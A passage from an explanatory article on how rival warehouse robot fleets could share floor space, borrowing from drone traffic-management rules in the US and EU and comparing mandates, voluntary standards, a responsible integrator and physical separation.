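4. If its blocks overlap with a flight of equal priority that is already in the index, it has to choose another route or time. An emergency flight can have higher priority.
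5. It registers the flight, and has to submit the current version code of every other plan it needed to check. If a code is missing or out of date, the index refuses.

The last step prevents a mistake that two robot fleets could easily make. Two operators planning through the same airspace at the same moment may both find it empty. Whichever registers second will lack the code for the first flight, so it has to check again. The companies need no central planner and don't have to reveal how they choose their routes.

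During the flight, the operator's software checks whether the drone stays inside its blocks. If the drone leaves them, the other affected companies get a notice.

In July 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised Wing and Zipline, two competing delivery companies, to fly in the same airspace near Dallas without observers on the ground, using this kind of traffic management. The announcement, made before those flights began, is evidence that a regulator accepted the method, but it contains no collision rate or count of the conflicts that sharing prevented. In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules for flights beyond the operator's sight, known as Part 108. Under the proposal, operators would have to check their plans for conflicts with other drones and monitor whether each flight keeps to its plan. They could do this themselves or buy the service from a certified provider.

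The European Union went further with its 2021 U-space regulation, which has applied since January 2023. In airspace that a country designates as U-space, drones need authorisation for each flight, and service providers must have arrangements for resolving conflicts between their customers' requests. Requests of equal priority are handled in the order they arrive. European law therefore requires competitors to coordinate the planned movements of drones, but it has no equivalent rule for warehouse robots.

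### What carries over to the ground

The shared index would suit a mixed site well because vendors A and B could keep their own fleet controls and register only the times their robots need each junction. A first-come, first-served rule would also answer O'Shei's objection that exchanging positions does not settle which robot yields.

Timing is harder. A robot 1.5 m long needs 2.25 s to clear a 3 m crossing at 2 m/s. If its arrival time is uncertain by 5 s either way, it has to reserve the crossing for 12.25 s, which allows at most about 290 passages an hour. If the uncertainty is 1 s either way, the reservation falls to 4.25 s and the limit rises to about 850. A robot that has to drive around dropped cartons and wait for people may not be able to predict its arrival to within 1 s until it is nearly there.

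Waiting also affects drones and forklifts differently. A drone that cannot get a slot stays on its pad, out of the way. A forklift that has reserved one junction and is waiting for the next blocks the aisle between them, so reservations can produce the deadlocks described earlier. A site could require each robot to reserve its whole route before setting off, as drones do, but this would close far more of the floor to other robots.

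The tolerances would also have to be much tighter. Under F3548, drones should stay inside their blocks for at least 95% of their flight time. If two drones each met that limit exactly, and independently of each other, at least one would be outside its block about 10% of the time. Operators can choose large blocks in open air and have other means of avoiding a collision, but a 3 m aisle has no room for large blocks.

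Flight plans also leave out anything that doesn't file one, such as the crane that two Amazon drones hit in Arizona. A junction schedule would likewise leave out the pedestrian at the crossing. Like a release zone, it would keep the two robots apart without protecting anyone on foot.

Perhaps the most useful thing to copy from drone delivery is that whoever controls access can require companies to participate. Wing and Zipline needed the FAA's permission to fly. A site operator similarly controls who may use its floor, and can make participation in the exchange a condition of purchase.

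### Compel, agree, appoint or separate

Supporters of mandatory sharing can argue that each company gains by withholding incident data and leaving the work to others. A legal duty would bind every vendor at once, so none would be at a disadvantage for sharing first. Deciding what to mandate is difficult because no large trial has shown which live messages make mixed sites safer. A bad format fixed in law could also last a long time, as Franklin notes that decades can pass between updates of safety regulations. The case for a mandate looks much stronger for facts that change slowly, such as braking limits, known faults and what an update alters. Vendors already have these facts, and integrators cannot do a proper assessment without them.

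Supporters of voluntary standards expect buyers to enforce them. The Robot Report says US customers must insist on compliance with Part 2 of R15.08. A3 now promotes ISO 21423 as a common basis for communication between brands, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Une nouvelle norme ISO permet à des robots mobiles de fabricants différents* (2026). Standards adapt faster than laws and let vendors agree on details that legislators would get wrong. But the communication standards exclude safety requirements, so a buyer who asks only for compatible robots will not get safety messages. Small buyers, such as a hospital buying six robots, also have much less influence over vendors than a retailer buying six hundred.

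Appointing one responsible integrator means everyone knows whom to call when the crossing turns out to be dangerous. This is close to what Part 2 already expects during installation. For the arrangement to work for the life of the site, the integrator needs a continuing contract, access to both vendors' safety information and the right to delay an update. Few integrators would accept the responsibility without those powers, and vendors may refuse to grant them. Researchers working with Volvo on its automated quarry also faced the legal side of this problem, as the University of York's description of the project cites a lack of adequate standards and legislation on ownership and liabilities.

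Separating the fleets needs the least cooperation. If A's forklifts and B's robots never use the same space, neither vendor has to disclose anything, and an update to one cannot upset the other. Walls and gates do this most reliably. Where both fleets need the same crossing, they can take turns. Suppose a signal gives A 40 s of every minute and B 10 s, with 5 s to clear the crossing after each turn. Robots that arrive at random wait on average

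20²/(2 × 60) ≈ 3.3 s for A, and 50²/(2 × 60) ≈ 21 s for B.

For A, that is slightly less than the 3.8 s a robot loses by slowing to 0.5 m/s, but for B it is a large delay. Both vendors' robots also have to obey the signal. Separation works poorly in hospital corridors, is impossible on most pavements, and does not protect a pedestrian who steps out in front of the forklift during A's turn. People need their own barrier or a forklift that is slow enough.

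On a warehouse floor, the site operator should probably combine these approaches. It can separate the fleets wherever that is easy and appoint someone to assess the areas they still share. For those areas, it needs both vendors to provide braking figures, notice of updates and access to data. It has the best chance of getting these before it signs the purchase contract. Once the robots are on the floor, it depends on the vendors' goodwill for anything the contract left out.
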